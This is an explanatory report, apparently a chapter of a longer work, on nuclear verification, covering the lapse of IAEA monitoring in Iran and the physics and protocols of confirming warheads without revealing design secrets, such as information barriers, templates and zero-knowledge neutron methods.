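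The agency had already found signs of undeclared material. In *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, Rauf (2025), a former head of verification policy at the agency, recounts that inspectors took samples at three Iranian sites in 2019 and 2020, found traces of nuclear work that Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s, and did not find Iran's explanations technically credible. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna argues in its *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* that the lack of any evidence of diversion to military purposes confirms that the programme is peaceful. That is a reasonable point about the declared stock, but it does not explain where the undeclared material came from or where it went.

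Iran's newest enrichment plant presents the opposite problem, because nobody has been able to check Iran's declaration. According to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. Seventeen months later, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

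### The 2021 arrangement: cameras on, recordings out of reach

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran let the agency monitor its uranium and also use cameras to monitor workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The parts contain no uranium, so no material balance covers them, and a finished centrifuge is easy to move. Inspectors therefore need an unbroken record of production to know how many centrifuges Iran has made.

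The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran's parliament later ordered an end to the extra monitoring, which the government set for 23 February 2021. Two days earlier, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Ali Akbar Salehi, agreed on a stopgap of up to three months. The cameras and other instruments would keep recording, but the agency would not see the results. According to The Iran Primer, Iran promised to hand over the recordings if Washington lifted its sanctions and to delete them "forever" if it did not. Murphy's 2021 Reuters report, *IAEA says talks with Iran continue as monitoring deal set to expire*, compares the arrangement to a black box and cites diplomats who said it included real-time measurements of enrichment.

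The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) records that the two sides extended the arrangement by one month, to 24 June. In a joint statement on 12 September, they agreed that inspectors could service the equipment and replace its storage media. The used media would stay in Iran under seals from both the agency and Iran's atomic energy organisation (IAEA, 2021).

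The arrangement produced evidence that would not otherwise have existed, and it gave Iran something to trade. Its weakness was that deletion depended on American sanctions and not on what the cameras had recorded. Iran could have erased everything on the same grounds whether it had secretly built a thousand extra centrifuges or none, so outsiders could have inferred nothing from the deletion. In the meantime, inspectors also could not tell whether a camera had failed or someone had blocked its view.

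### The missing memory unit at Karaj

One of the monitored workshops was in the TESA complex at Karaj, west of Tehran. Iran said a drone attacked it on 23 June 2021, and blamed Israel. Iran then removed all four of the agency's cameras. When it let inspectors see them on 4 September, one was destroyed, another was badly damaged and two seemed intact, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). The destroyed camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing.

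Later that month, Iran let inspectors service the equipment everywhere except at the Karaj workshop. Iran's ambassador, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the joint statement's phrase "identified equipment" deliberately excluded Karaj because Iranian security and judicial authorities were still investigating the attack (Euronews, 2021). Grossi insisted that the agreement covered the workshop.

The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* reports that Iran then denied, in a letter of 28 October, any legal duty to let inspectors replace the cameras. Iran also raised the possibility that the attackers had used them. Grossi rejected this "categorically". The IAEA (2021) explained that the cameras were ordinary commercial models, which it checked on delivery and kept under continuous control afterwards. Grossi offered to let Iranian officials examine them with inspectors present.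 The offer was sensible because a host has good reason to worry about what a foreign camera in a sensitive workshop might transmit, whether or not Iran's suspicion was sincere.

On 15 December the two sides agreed to install new cameras, but they did not settle what had happened to the missing memory unit. Two days later a reporter asked Grossi whether the attack could have made it disappear, and he replied, "We have doubts about that", according to AFP's *UN nuclear chief casts 'doubt' on missing Iran data* (2021). Tasnim's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site* cites an unnamed Iranian official who maintained that the attack had destroyed the unit. An explosion that wrecks a camera can also wreck its memory, but it would usually leave fragments, and Iran had shown inspectors the remains of the camera without any of the memory unit. Neither account can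 be confirmed without the unit or its remains.

In June 2022 Iran removed all the monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the 2015 deal. The IAEA (2025) later said it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows (flexible joints between rotor sections), heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The agency added that it would "not be possible to restore" this knowledge.

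### After the strikes of June 2025

Inspectors could still check the uranium itself, because Iran's basic safeguards agreement under the NPT still applied. They visited Iranian plants almost daily until Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for safety reasons.

The agency estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. It had verified 432.9 kg of that 60% material. The other 8 kg was uranium that the agency had included in its estimate but not verified itself, rather than a shortfall like the one in the invented plant. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports Grossi's warning that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs. This agrees with the arithmetic,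 since 60% of 440.9 kg is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten and a half times 25 kg. Rauf estimates that the material would fit into 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm wide.

In September 2025, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, after the return of United Nations sanctions and a critical resolution by the agency's board. American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February 2026. By June, the agency had received no information about any declared site except the Bushehr power station, which it inspected from 1 to 3 June. Satellite pictures had shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium, but could not show what the vehicles carried.

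The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a condensed version of the agency's report of 13 November, describes a memorandum that Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed on 17 June. Under a final agreement, Iran would have dealt with its enriched uranium by methods that included diluting it on site under the agency's supervision, which would have given inspectors a chance to measure it. Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July.

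Grossi wrote in the November report that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier and could not conclude "that there has been no diversion", according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The article puts the unverified stock at 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched material. Both figures are carried forward from June 2025, and nobody outside Iran has measured the stock since.

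#### Whose fault is the gap?

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2026), calls the loss of continuity of knowledge "a direct consequence of the unlawful war". He argues that Iran has not suspended its obligations but cannot perform them, because no country could safely open sites that its enemies are bombing and threatening to bomb again. He invokes the treaty-law rules on impossibility and fundamental change of circumstances, and points out that the agency withdrew its own inspectors because of the danger. He also says the agency has never reported the diversion of even one gram.

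The agency replies that nothing in the safeguards agreement allows Iran to suspend it. It acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation and has offered to take Iran's security concerns into account. But it points out that the agreement requires a report "without delay" on the damaged sites and the material in them, and Iran has not provided one.

Iran's argument is strongest for the bombed sites, because the attacks broke the record of the uranium stock and a list of where the uranium is now could serve as a target list. The argument is weaker for the undamaged sites, since Iran has let inspectors into Bushehr even though attacks struck that site in 2026. The argument also does not explain the lost record of centrifuge production, which ended when Iran removed the equipment three years before the war. Some of Iran's conditions go beyond safety. In November 2026 Gharibabadi,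 by then deputy foreign minister, said that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently and Iran's demands had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

### What inspectors could still find out

If inspectors returned with full access, they could measure what still exists, but they could not watch what happened while they were away.

| Subject | What later access could establish | What would remain uncertain |
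|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | Weight and enrichment of every cylinder Iran presents | Amounts that Iran attributes to bomb damage; cylinders it does not present |
| Centrifuges | Number and type at the places inspectors visit | How many Iran made after February 2021, and whether others exist elsewhere |
| Heavy water and ore concentrate | Present stocks at declared sites | How much Iran produced and used unobserved |
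| Karaj workshop | Its present equipment and activity | What the destroyed camera recorded, unless its memory turns up |

Inspectors would have a good starting point for the uranium. Rauf notes that the agency has records from just before the strikes, including a count of tagged cylinders by quantity and enrichment. He proposes that its specialists help Iran recover and catalogue the material and reconstruct each plant's accounts. This would establish a verified stock as the new baseline from which normal accounting could resume.

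Suppose Iran presented cylinders containing 400 kg of the 60% uranium and said that bombs had scattered the remaining 40.9 kg. If inspectors estimated from samples that the rubble contained 30 kg, with a typical error of 10 kg, 10.9 kg would be unaccounted for, about as much as measurement error alone might produce. But if the rubble were too dangerous to sample, they could not determine what had happened to the 40.9 kg, almost enough for a bomb. Even a perfect baseline would not show whether somebody had examined or copied something in the meantime, or built a centrifuge that now stands in an undeclared hall.

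### Terms for a record that the host keeps

The Iranian case suggests that an agreement of this kind should list each camera by location and serial number. Iran and the agency agreed on the words "identified equipment" without such a list, which left room for them to disagree within two weeks about whether those words covered Karaj.

Custody of the recordings is harder. Two seals on a box let each side notice if the other opens it, but the host could still destroy the box. The agency could keep an encrypted copy abroad while a third country held the key and released it only on agreed conditions, but the host would have to trust the two not to collude. If the host won't accept that risk, inspectors could take away only a hash of each day's recording, a short digital fingerprint that test-ban stations also use. Inspectors couldn't use the hash to see the pictures or recover a deleted recording,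 but they could later check whether the host had altered or left out a day.

The agreement needs a deadline for letting inspectors service the recording equipment before its storage fills up. The Algemeiner's *Iran Still Denying Inspectors ‘Essential’ Access to Workshop* mentions that the memory cards at the Iranian sites were due to fill up, so a dispute of a few weeks over access could have created a gap in the record. The agreement also needs a deadline for viewing the recordings, based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. Inspectors normally check highly enriched uranium about once a month because that conversion could be quick, and a recording they see two years later gives no timely warning.

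The parties should also have a rule for counting production during a gap in the record. At Karaj, about 175 days passed between the attack and the agreement on new cameras. If the workshop could make parts for ten centrifuges a day (an invented figure), Iran could have made parts for anywhere from zero to 1,750 centrifuges in that time. Inspectors could use the upper figure for planning until Iran narrowed the range with purchase records, leftover materials or an inspection of the machine tools. The range would be the same whether saboteurs or the host had caused the gap, so the parties could agree on it without first agreeing on who was to blame.

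## Checking a warhead without seeing the measurement

An IAEA inspector can check a cylinder of uranium by weighing it and sending a sample to a laboratory. Inspectors can't check a nuclear warhead this way, because the measurements that would prove it genuine would also help others copy it.

Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own energies. A gamma spectrum counts the rays at each energy, so it shows which isotopes a warhead contains. The layers around the core absorb low-energy rays more than high-energy ones, so the spectrum also gives some indication of their thickness. A radiograph, an image made by sending neutrons or X-rays through the warhead, would show its shape. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) warns that such details could help other countries build or improve weapons. A state could also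 lose confidence in its own deterrent if an adversary learned to model its warheads precisely.

Past treaties mostly avoided the problem by limiting missiles, bombers and launchers. New START counted deployed strategic warheads, 2,893 for the two countries together in their last exchange of data. It left out warheads in storage, shorter-range weapons and retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. A treaty that covered these would require inspectors to judge what is inside closed containers in storerooms and dismantlement plants. Without measurements, a host that promised to dismantle 100 warheads could hand over 90 real ones and ten dummies, and secretly keep ten warheads that no longer appear in its declared total.

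Inspectors who watched a warhead being dismantled would learn too much about its design. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes trials held in the 1960s under an American programme called Cloudgap. A 1969 report on the trials concluded that even with the least intrusive inspection, "many items of classified weapon design information would be revealed".

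### Neutron readings under the INF Treaty and START

Some useful checks need very little information. Plutonium emits neutrons by itself, mainly from the isotope plutonium-240, which gives off about 1,000 neutrons per gram per second. Four kilograms of plutonium with 6% plutonium-240 would emit about 240,000 neutrons a second, enough for a simple detector to pick up through a missile canister.

INF inspectors at Soviet bases could use neutron readings to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25 inside closed canisters, because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one.

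Under START I, inspectors counted the reentry vehicles on selected missiles. The host could cover them, as long as the covers did not hide how many there were. If the host said that an object was not nuclear, inspectors could hold a neutron detector next to it to check. New START kept a similar check. If the host was honest, the measurement revealed no nuclear secrets, because the object contained no nuclear material.

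But the check works poorly for uranium weapons, because highly enriched uranium emits very few neutrons. A neutron count also can't prove that an object is a warhead, because a tenth of a microgram of californium-252, a laboratory neutron source, emits about as many neutrons as those four kilograms of plutonium.

### Attributes and templates

To confirm that an object is a warhead, an inspector can test it for general properties, called attributes, or compare it with a template, a warhead already accepted as genuine. Yan and Glaser review both approaches in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*.

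An attribute test might check whether the object contains more than 2 kg of plutonium. Even a positive result reveals something about the mass, so the parties have to fix the threshold in advance. If an inspector knew that the mass was between 2 and 6 kg and could choose a new threshold for each test, each result could halve the range. After ten tests, the inspector would know the mass to within 4 grams.

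A host with spare plutonium could also put 2.1 kg of it in a container, pass that off as a warhead and keep the real one. Checking for more attributes, such as a symmetrical shape or the presence of high explosive, makes a dummy harder to build but discloses more about the real weapon.

A template is a recorded fingerprint of a reference warhead. The best-known template device, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), came from Sandia, the American weapons laboratory where Simmons worked on data authentication. It sorts gamma rays into 16 energy bins, so the fingerprint is only 16 numbers. TRIS grew out of a system that confirms the identity of plutonium cores in closed containers. The Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads, has used that system since 1994.

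Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, demonstrate the comparison with 12 bins. Their device counts 262,144 gamma rays and compares the number in each bin, N, with the template's number, T:

χ² = sum of (N − T)² ÷ T over all bins

If the template has 10,000 counts in one bin and the device records 10,100, that bin adds 1 to the total, about what random variation produces. If the device records 10,600, the bin adds 36. If an object fails when its total exceeds 30, that bin alone is enough to fail it. A genuine object would exceed 30 only about once in 1,000 tests. Glaser and his colleagues measured a 4.5 kg plutonium ball 100 times, and it passed every time.

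Real warheads of one type differ slightly in age, composition and manufacture. The parties may therefore have to accept larger differences between measurements, which makes a good fake more likely to pass. Uranium is harder to fingerprint because surrounding materials easily absorb the low-energy gamma rays of uranium-235. A device from Oak Ridge National Laboratory can use an external radiation source to produce a stronger signal. In a blind test, it correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components, but it had no way to hide the data.

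Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit a treaty covering many warheads of the same type and are harder to cheat. Attributes have a practical advantage, since inspectors can test the device on unclassified plutonium and nobody has to store a secret template between visits.

### From the detector to the light

Either kind of test produces data that the inspector is not allowed to see. An information barrier is a set of hardware and procedures that processes the secret measurement and releases only an agreed result.

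In an information barrier that measures gamma rays, each ray that strikes the detector causes an electrical pulse whose size depends on the ray's energy. The electronics measure the pulse and add one to the count in the bin for that energy range. Once there are enough counts, a processor compares them with the template or the threshold and switches on a green light for a pass or a red one for a failure. TRIS handled the secret data on a "red" side, which passed only the result to a "black" side that communicated with the user.

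The counting time can also leak secrets. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, points out that a short count indicates a strong source. At 2,000 counts a second, the 12-bin device needs 131 seconds to reach its total, but it would need only 66 for an object twice as radioactive. The device's designers suggest that it always wait for an agreed time before showing a result. The host also has to check the equipment for radio signals, sound and other emissions. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, add that the device should keep no secret data when switched off, and that a breakdown must not release any.

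### Who handles the device last

The host needs certification, the assurance that the device reveals no secrets and is safe to use. The inspector needs equipment authentication, the assurance that it works as designed and shows true results. A digital signature on the result would not give the inspector that assurance, because a rigged device can sign a false "pass".

Ordinary testing won't settle the matter either, because a device could contain what Tolk calls a "hidden switch", which lets it perform correctly in every test and then give a false result during an inspection. Such a switch can be tiny. A paper in INMM's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), the proceedings of a workshop for nuclear materials specialists, describes altering the impurities that control how a transistor behaves. Inspection methods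 of the time could not reliably detect these changes.

Each side wants to be the last to examine the device in private, because the host could install a switch that turns on the green light for a dummy warhead and the inspector could install a transmitter. After the measurement, the host will normally refuse to let the inspector open the device, because it may still contain traces of the secret data.

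In *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Philippe, Barak and Glaser write that most projects end up assuming that the host will supply the barrier. That makes certification fairly easy but authentication extremely difficult, especially because the inspector has to work in the host's building and perhaps with the host's tools.

### Sharing out the work of building it

MacArthur and his colleagues propose that the two sides design the device together and build several identical copies. The host examines and certifies all of them. The inspector then picks one at random for the measurement and takes home at least one other to dismantle. The host is still the last to examine the chosen copy in private, but it does so before it knows which copy the inspector will use.

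As with the identical seismic sensors, if the host rigs only one copy in ten, the inspector will probably choose another. If it rigs all ten, the inspector is certain to take a rigged copy home, and the method then depends on whether the inspector's laboratory can find the alteration. Seals must also protect the chosen copy until the measurement. Tolk also recommends buying parts anonymously, so that a supplier who wants to plant a switch does not know which parts to alter.

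The roles can also be reversed. Kowitt and colleagues describe a scheme in which the inspector supplies n copies, and the host takes all but two of them apart. The two sides then use the remaining pair interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected substitution at

p = 2 ÷ [n(n − 1)]

If two of ten copies are rigged, the chance that they are the two that survive is one in 45. A single rigged copy would survive one time in five, and a host that fears a hidden transmitter has to worry about even one.

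*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a device in which the host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data and the inspector supplies the firmware, the built-in program that runs on it. Each side brings its own unit to receive the result. The inspector then knows what the program is supposed to do, and the host knows that the hardware contains no foreign transmitter. But the inspector must still trust the host's chip to run the program faithfully, and the host must check that the program does not encode a message in a sequence of passes and failures, much as a rigged sensor can hide a message in valid signatures.

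Philippe, Barak and Glaser suggest a barrier that the inspector supplies and the host uses only once. The host makes the measurements, commits to the results without disclosing them, and then tests the barrier in any way it likes, even destructively. The host releases the results once it is satisfied that the barrier did only what it was supposed to do.

Hidden alterations are easier to find in very old electronics. Glaser's group built its 12-bin device around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors. Glaser (2018), in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, argues that the chip's designers had no reason to plant a back door, since nobody then expected it to measure warheads. That is persuasive for a chip that really dates from the 1970s, but the inspector still has to make sure the host has not substituted a modern copy.

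The same device reads its template from a punched card. Before the first inspection, it displays a hash of the card, a digital fingerprint like those that protect test-ban stations' data. If the hash is the same at later inspections, the host has not changed the template. The card also contains up to 208 bits that the host chooses, so the inspector can't find the template by trying likely numbers until the hash matches. If the host later agrees to disclose part of the template, it can lay a mask with holes over the card.

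None of these ideas has yet produced a barrier that both sides accept. Glaser and his colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had authenticated one. They knew of only one barrier that the United States had certified for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, and those visitors had no way to authenticate it.

### The Trilateral Initiative and the UK–Norway exercises

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA studied how the agency could check material from dismantled weapons without learning secrets. This Trilateral Initiative led Russian weapons scientists, with support from two American laboratories, to design a barrier called AVNG. It combined a neutron counter with a gamma-ray detector and tested three attributes:

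- whether plutonium was present
- whether there was more than 2 kg of it
- whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as in weapon-grade material

The initiative ended before the device was ready, but the two governments continued the work under another agreement. In June 2009, the scientists demonstrated AVNG to a Russian and American audience at Sarov, a closed Russian city where nuclear weapons are designed. They tested it on several kilograms of plutonium, in a secure mode that hid the measurements and in an open mode that showed them. Each side could see that the device gave correct answers for known samples, but a device with a hidden switch could have passed the same demonstration.

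In 2007, the United Kingdom and Norway began a joint project on verifying warhead dismantlement. *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, describes it as the first such work between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. Their organisation, the London research centre VERTIC, observed the project independently. Part of the project covered managed access, which means letting inspectors into a sensitive site without exposing everything in it. In the exercise, inspectors made a familiarisation visit and then a monitoring visit, with Norway playing the country giving up a weapon.

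The other part was a jointly designed information barrier, which checked for plutonium and compared its isotopes with a declared threshold. The partners tried it on a mock bomb called Odin, with radioactive cobalt and sodium in place of plutonium. Using substitutes let them discuss every technical detail without risking secrets, but it also meant that the trial provided little evidence of how the barrier would handle the more complicated gamma spectrum of a real warhead.

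The INMM workshop paper favours a different approach but concedes that the project showed how strong a barrier can be. It expresses doubt that any electronic barrier would convince both a truly sceptical host and a truly sceptical inspector.

### The Princeton method: cancelling out the secret

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed never recording the secret. They borrowed from zero-knowledge proofs, procedures that show that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

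The workshop paper explains the method with marbles. A host has two cups and wants to prove that they contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. Say there are 37 in each. The host secretly puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets, and the inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket. The inspector then counts 100 marbles in each bucket. The count would be 100 whatever the secret number was, so the inspector learns nothing about it.

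If the cups instead contain 37 and 30, the host can prepare buckets with 63 and 70. But half the time the inspector will pour the 37 into the bucket with 70 and the 30 into the bucket with 63, giving totals of 107 and 93. If the host cheats this way in five independent rounds, its chance of escaping detection every time is (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, so the inspector has about a 97% chance of catching it.

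The real method uses neutrons instead of marbles. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when fast neutrons hit them. The bubbles stay in place and accumulate, so the host can preload a tube with bubbles before the inspection. No electronics record the neutrons, which rules out a hidden switch in the detector.

Suppose a tube would record 5,000 neutrons with nothing in front of it, and 2,000 behind a certain part of the warhead. The host preloads it with 3,000. Behind a thinner part that lets 3,500 through, the preload is 1,500. When the warhead matches, every tube ends up with about 5,000, and the image is flat. The inspection then runs as follows:

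1. The host presents a reference warhead, the item to be checked and a set of preloaded tubes for each.
2. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which item.
3. A neutron beam passes through each item into its tubes, while both sides measure the strength of the beam.
4. Both sides count the bubbles and apply a statistical test they agreed on beforehand.
5. The inspector can then have tubes cleared and exposed again to make sure that they work.

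#### Why the noise matters

Neutron counts vary at random. A count that averages 5,000 has a typical spread of √5,000, or about 71, so roughly two-thirds of the totals should fall between 4,929 and 5,071. A dummy that let through 2,300 neutrons where the warhead lets through 2,000 would produce a total of 5,300, which is above the average by more than four times the typical spread.

The variation in the total count could reveal the secret. If the host preloaded exactly 3,000 bubbles every time, only the 2,000 from the measurement would vary, with a spread of √2,000, or about 45. After enough inspections, an inspector could calculate the 2,000 from that spread. The preloads therefore have to vary at random too. The total then has a spread of √5,000, or about 71, regardless of how the 5,000 is split between preload and measurement.

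Glaser (2015) presented simulations with totals of 5,000, in which a genuine item left no visible image. The workshop paper simulated an array of 367 tubes. In an array that size, about one tube should differ from the average by more than three standard deviations by chance, so the parties have to judge the whole image rather than the tube that differs most.

#### The experiment with metal cubes

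*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a small version built at Princeton. Two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under a metal hood stood in for the warhead. A single row of seven tubes sat behind them, and repeated exposures brought the expected total in each tube to 1,191 bubbles.

When the pattern of cubes matched the reference, the totals varied about as much as chance predicts. A genuine item would show a deviation at least that large 47% of the time. The team then tested four dummies. One had the pattern swapped from left to right, one had an extra steel cube, and one had a steel cube missing. The tubes detected all three changes beyond reasonable doubt. The fourth dummy had an aluminium cube where the reference had steel. A genuine item would produce a result that extreme about 1.3% of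 the time, so parties who tolerated false alarms in only 1% of tests would have accepted this dummy. More counts or repeated tests would make the substitution easier to detect.

The experiment used one beam energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material. Within those limits, it confirmed that the preloads and measurements cancel out as intended.

Philippe and colleagues also calculated how well a determined host could do. Suppose it presents one real reference warhead with nine dummies, and prepares nine of the ten preloads to suit the dummies. The inspector has a one in ten chance of giving the only genuine preload to the reference, in which case everything matches. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the test might miss with a probability β. The host's chance of escaping is at most

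1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten items and β = 0.1, that is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. Repeating the inspection lowers it further. The leftover image from a failed test may also reveal part of the weapon's design, which is another reason not to cheat.

Honest mistakes can bring that penalty too. If a technician puts the tubes in the wrong order or a warhead stands slightly out of line, the inspector may see something secret. In their review, *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015), Marleau, Brubaker and other specialists from Sandia and Los Alamos count this among the method's main weaknesses. But they say the inspector's last-minute choice is valuable with any kind of detector.

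They also note that zero-knowledge proofs don't fully suit diplomacy. In cryptography, such a proof convinces only the person who made the random choices, because anyone else might suspect the two sides of staging the exchange. In arms control, the host and the inspector may both want to convince other governments.

### The MIT method: foils and a circuit without software

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) use foils to scramble the measurement. According to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026), the original version of their method relies on nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which an atomic nucleus absorbs gamma rays of certain exact energies and re-emits them. A gamma-ray beam passes through the warhead and then strikes foils made of the same isotopes. The more of an isotope the warhead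 contains, the fewer rays at the energies it absorbs reach the foils to be re-emitted.

The host keeps the thickness of the foils secret. Suppose the warhead lets 20% of the relevant rays through and the foil sends 0.5% of those to the detector. A warhead that lets 40% through and a foil that sends on 0.25% would give the same signal, so an inspector who doesn't know the foil's thickness can't tell the two cases apart. But if the reference warhead and another item give the same signal with the same foils, they probably match.

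R. Scott Kemp, one of the inventors, announced the method in 2016 as "the first unspoofable warhead verification system". Later claims from MIT have been narrower. Kowitt and colleagues use neutrons instead of gamma rays, and address the worry that a digital recorder would collect far more data than the inspector needs.

Their circuit has about 500 simple parts, such as resistors and single transistors, that an inspector can X-ray or test one at a time. Only 15 of them carry the full signal from the neutron detector. The circuit contains no software. Neutrons of different energies take different times to cross the two metres from the source to the detector. Uranium-235 absorbs many of those that would otherwise arrive after about 56 microseconds. The circuit counts arrivals between 54 and 58 microseconds and, for comparison, between 95 and 105 microseconds, when uranium has no such effect.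 It blocks the rest. The inspector reads the two counts from a row of lights and divides one by the other.

The team tested the circuit at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, with another uranium foil in the beam in place of the secret one. Highly enriched uranium, which represented a genuine item, gave a ratio of 0.372, while a plate of depleted uranium, which represented a hoax, gave 0.482. The difference is about six times the combined uncertainty, and a second measurement of the enriched uranium on another day agreed with the first.

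This hoax was easy to catch because the two samples were at opposite extremes of enrichment. The neutron source was also unstable, and the main result comes from the two days when it worked properly. The team has not yet tested the circuit on plutonium or on an object with the right materials in the wrong shape. It also acknowledges that a host could tamper with the detector, power supply or cables, which the simple circuit does not protect.

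### CONFIDANTE: two warheads and one detector

The inspector still can't freely examine the preloaded tubes in the Princeton method or the secret foils in the MIT method, which makes the equipment harder to authenticate. Marleau (2025) argues in the *COGNIZANT Final Summary Report* that the tubes and foils are themselves a kind of information barrier.

His alternative at Sandia, called CONFIDANTE, contains nothing secret. Two items stand on opposite sides of a single neutron detector, and a mask with a pattern of openings turns around the detector. One half of the mask is the reverse of the other, so wherever one item faces an opening, the other faces solid material.

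In the simplest case, half of the mask is open and half is solid. Suppose the detector receives 900 neutrons from an item through the open half and 100 through the solid half. With two identical items the total is always 1,000, because 900 come from one and 100 from the other. If the second item is 20% weaker, the total is 980 when the opening faces the first item and 820 when it faces the second. A steady count therefore shows that the items match, and the inspector never sees how much each one contributed.

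Marleau's team replaced the computer with a simple counter and two alarms. The host sets the mask to a position of its choice, the inspector starts the count, and an alarm goes off if the total is too high or too low. The inspector does not see the total. Both sides can open the system beforehand and test it with a radioactive source they have kept in joint custody.

In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) describe twenty laboratory trials. They moved pairs of matched sources in circles to imitate rings of radioactive material. Matching pairs had radii of 5, 10 or 15 cm, and in the mismatched pairs one ring was 2 cm larger. They conclude that the results support their models and that the alarm rates are high enough to encourage a host to comply.

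In August 2025 the team took CONFIDANTE and COGNIZANT, its gamma-ray counterpart, to Pantex. There it measured two warhead-like assemblies from which the plant had removed the explosives and electrical parts. Marleau reports that the systems could show both a match and a mismatch, using neutrons and two ranges of gamma rays, one suited to plutonium and one to uranium. The assemblies were far closer to real warheads than metal cubes or uranium foils. The summary gives no error rates. The plan also allowed the team to construct a "matching pair" from two measurements of one object if Pantex had no identical pair. Such a pair would not show how much two real warheads of the same type differ.

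CONFIDANTE can also leak a little. The detector has a certain width, so the count varies slightly as the edge of an opening passes across it. One short measurement reveals almost nothing, but Marleau warns that someone who saved the data from many repetitions might extract design information.

### Where the reference warhead comes from

Templates, preloaded tubes, foils and CONFIDANTE can all show that two objects match, but not that either is a warhead. The Sandia and Los Alamos reviewers called this the problem of the "hidden authenticated standard". Every item a host declares might match the others because they all give the same test result as an empty container.

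The usual answer is to take the reference warhead from a deployed missile that the inspector picks at random. The host has a strong reason to put real warheads on its missiles, and it does not know which missile the inspector will choose. If 10 of 200 deployed warheads were dummies, a single random pick would have a 5% chance of being a dummy. If the inspector picked three and compared them, any mixture of dummies and real warheads would produce a mismatch. The deception would succeed only if all three were dummies, a chance of less than one in 10,000.

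Once the reference warhead leaves the missile, seals and guards have to maintain continuity of knowledge, as they do for the IAEA's uranium cylinders. If that continuity is broken, later comparisons with the warhead lose their value. A punched-card template reduces this burden because the inspector needs the reference only once, to validate the card. With CONFIDANTE, a warhead that has matched the reference can replace it in the next comparison, but small differences can add up. If each comparison tolerates a 2% difference, then after ten comparisons an accepted item could differ from the original reference by more than 20%.

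Retired warheads are harder to check, and a dismantlement treaty might well begin with them. If no missile still carries a certain type, the inspector can't take a reference from one. An attribute test could at least show that a retired item contains weapon-grade plutonium. Records could help too, if the host began keeping them while the type was still in service. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a system in which a host commits to secret records of its warheads and later proves statements about them without disclosing the rest. Its designers have built working software and simulated its use. Such records might show that a warhead now in storage was once on a missile, but inspectors would still need a tag or seal that stayed on the warhead throughout to confirm that it is the one the record describes.

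## Judging compliance when evidence is partial or secret

Every method described so far can leave an inspector in doubt. A plant's uranium may come up 6 kg short because of theft or measurement error, and a genuine warhead may fail a comparison because someone positioned it slightly wrong. The inspecting government then has to decide what it believes and how to respond.

The Congressional Research Service describes three stages after monitoring. In analysis, specialists sort the data and compare sources to resolve ambiguities. In evaluation, political leaders decide whether the findings are consistent with the treaty. In resolution, a government that has found a violation raises it with the other side, and if the violation continues, it can change its own forces or leave the treaty. Krass, in his 1985 book for SIPRI, wanted the two sides to talk earlier, with their experts working through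 any ambiguity before either government spoke of a violation, because a public charge is hard to withdraw.

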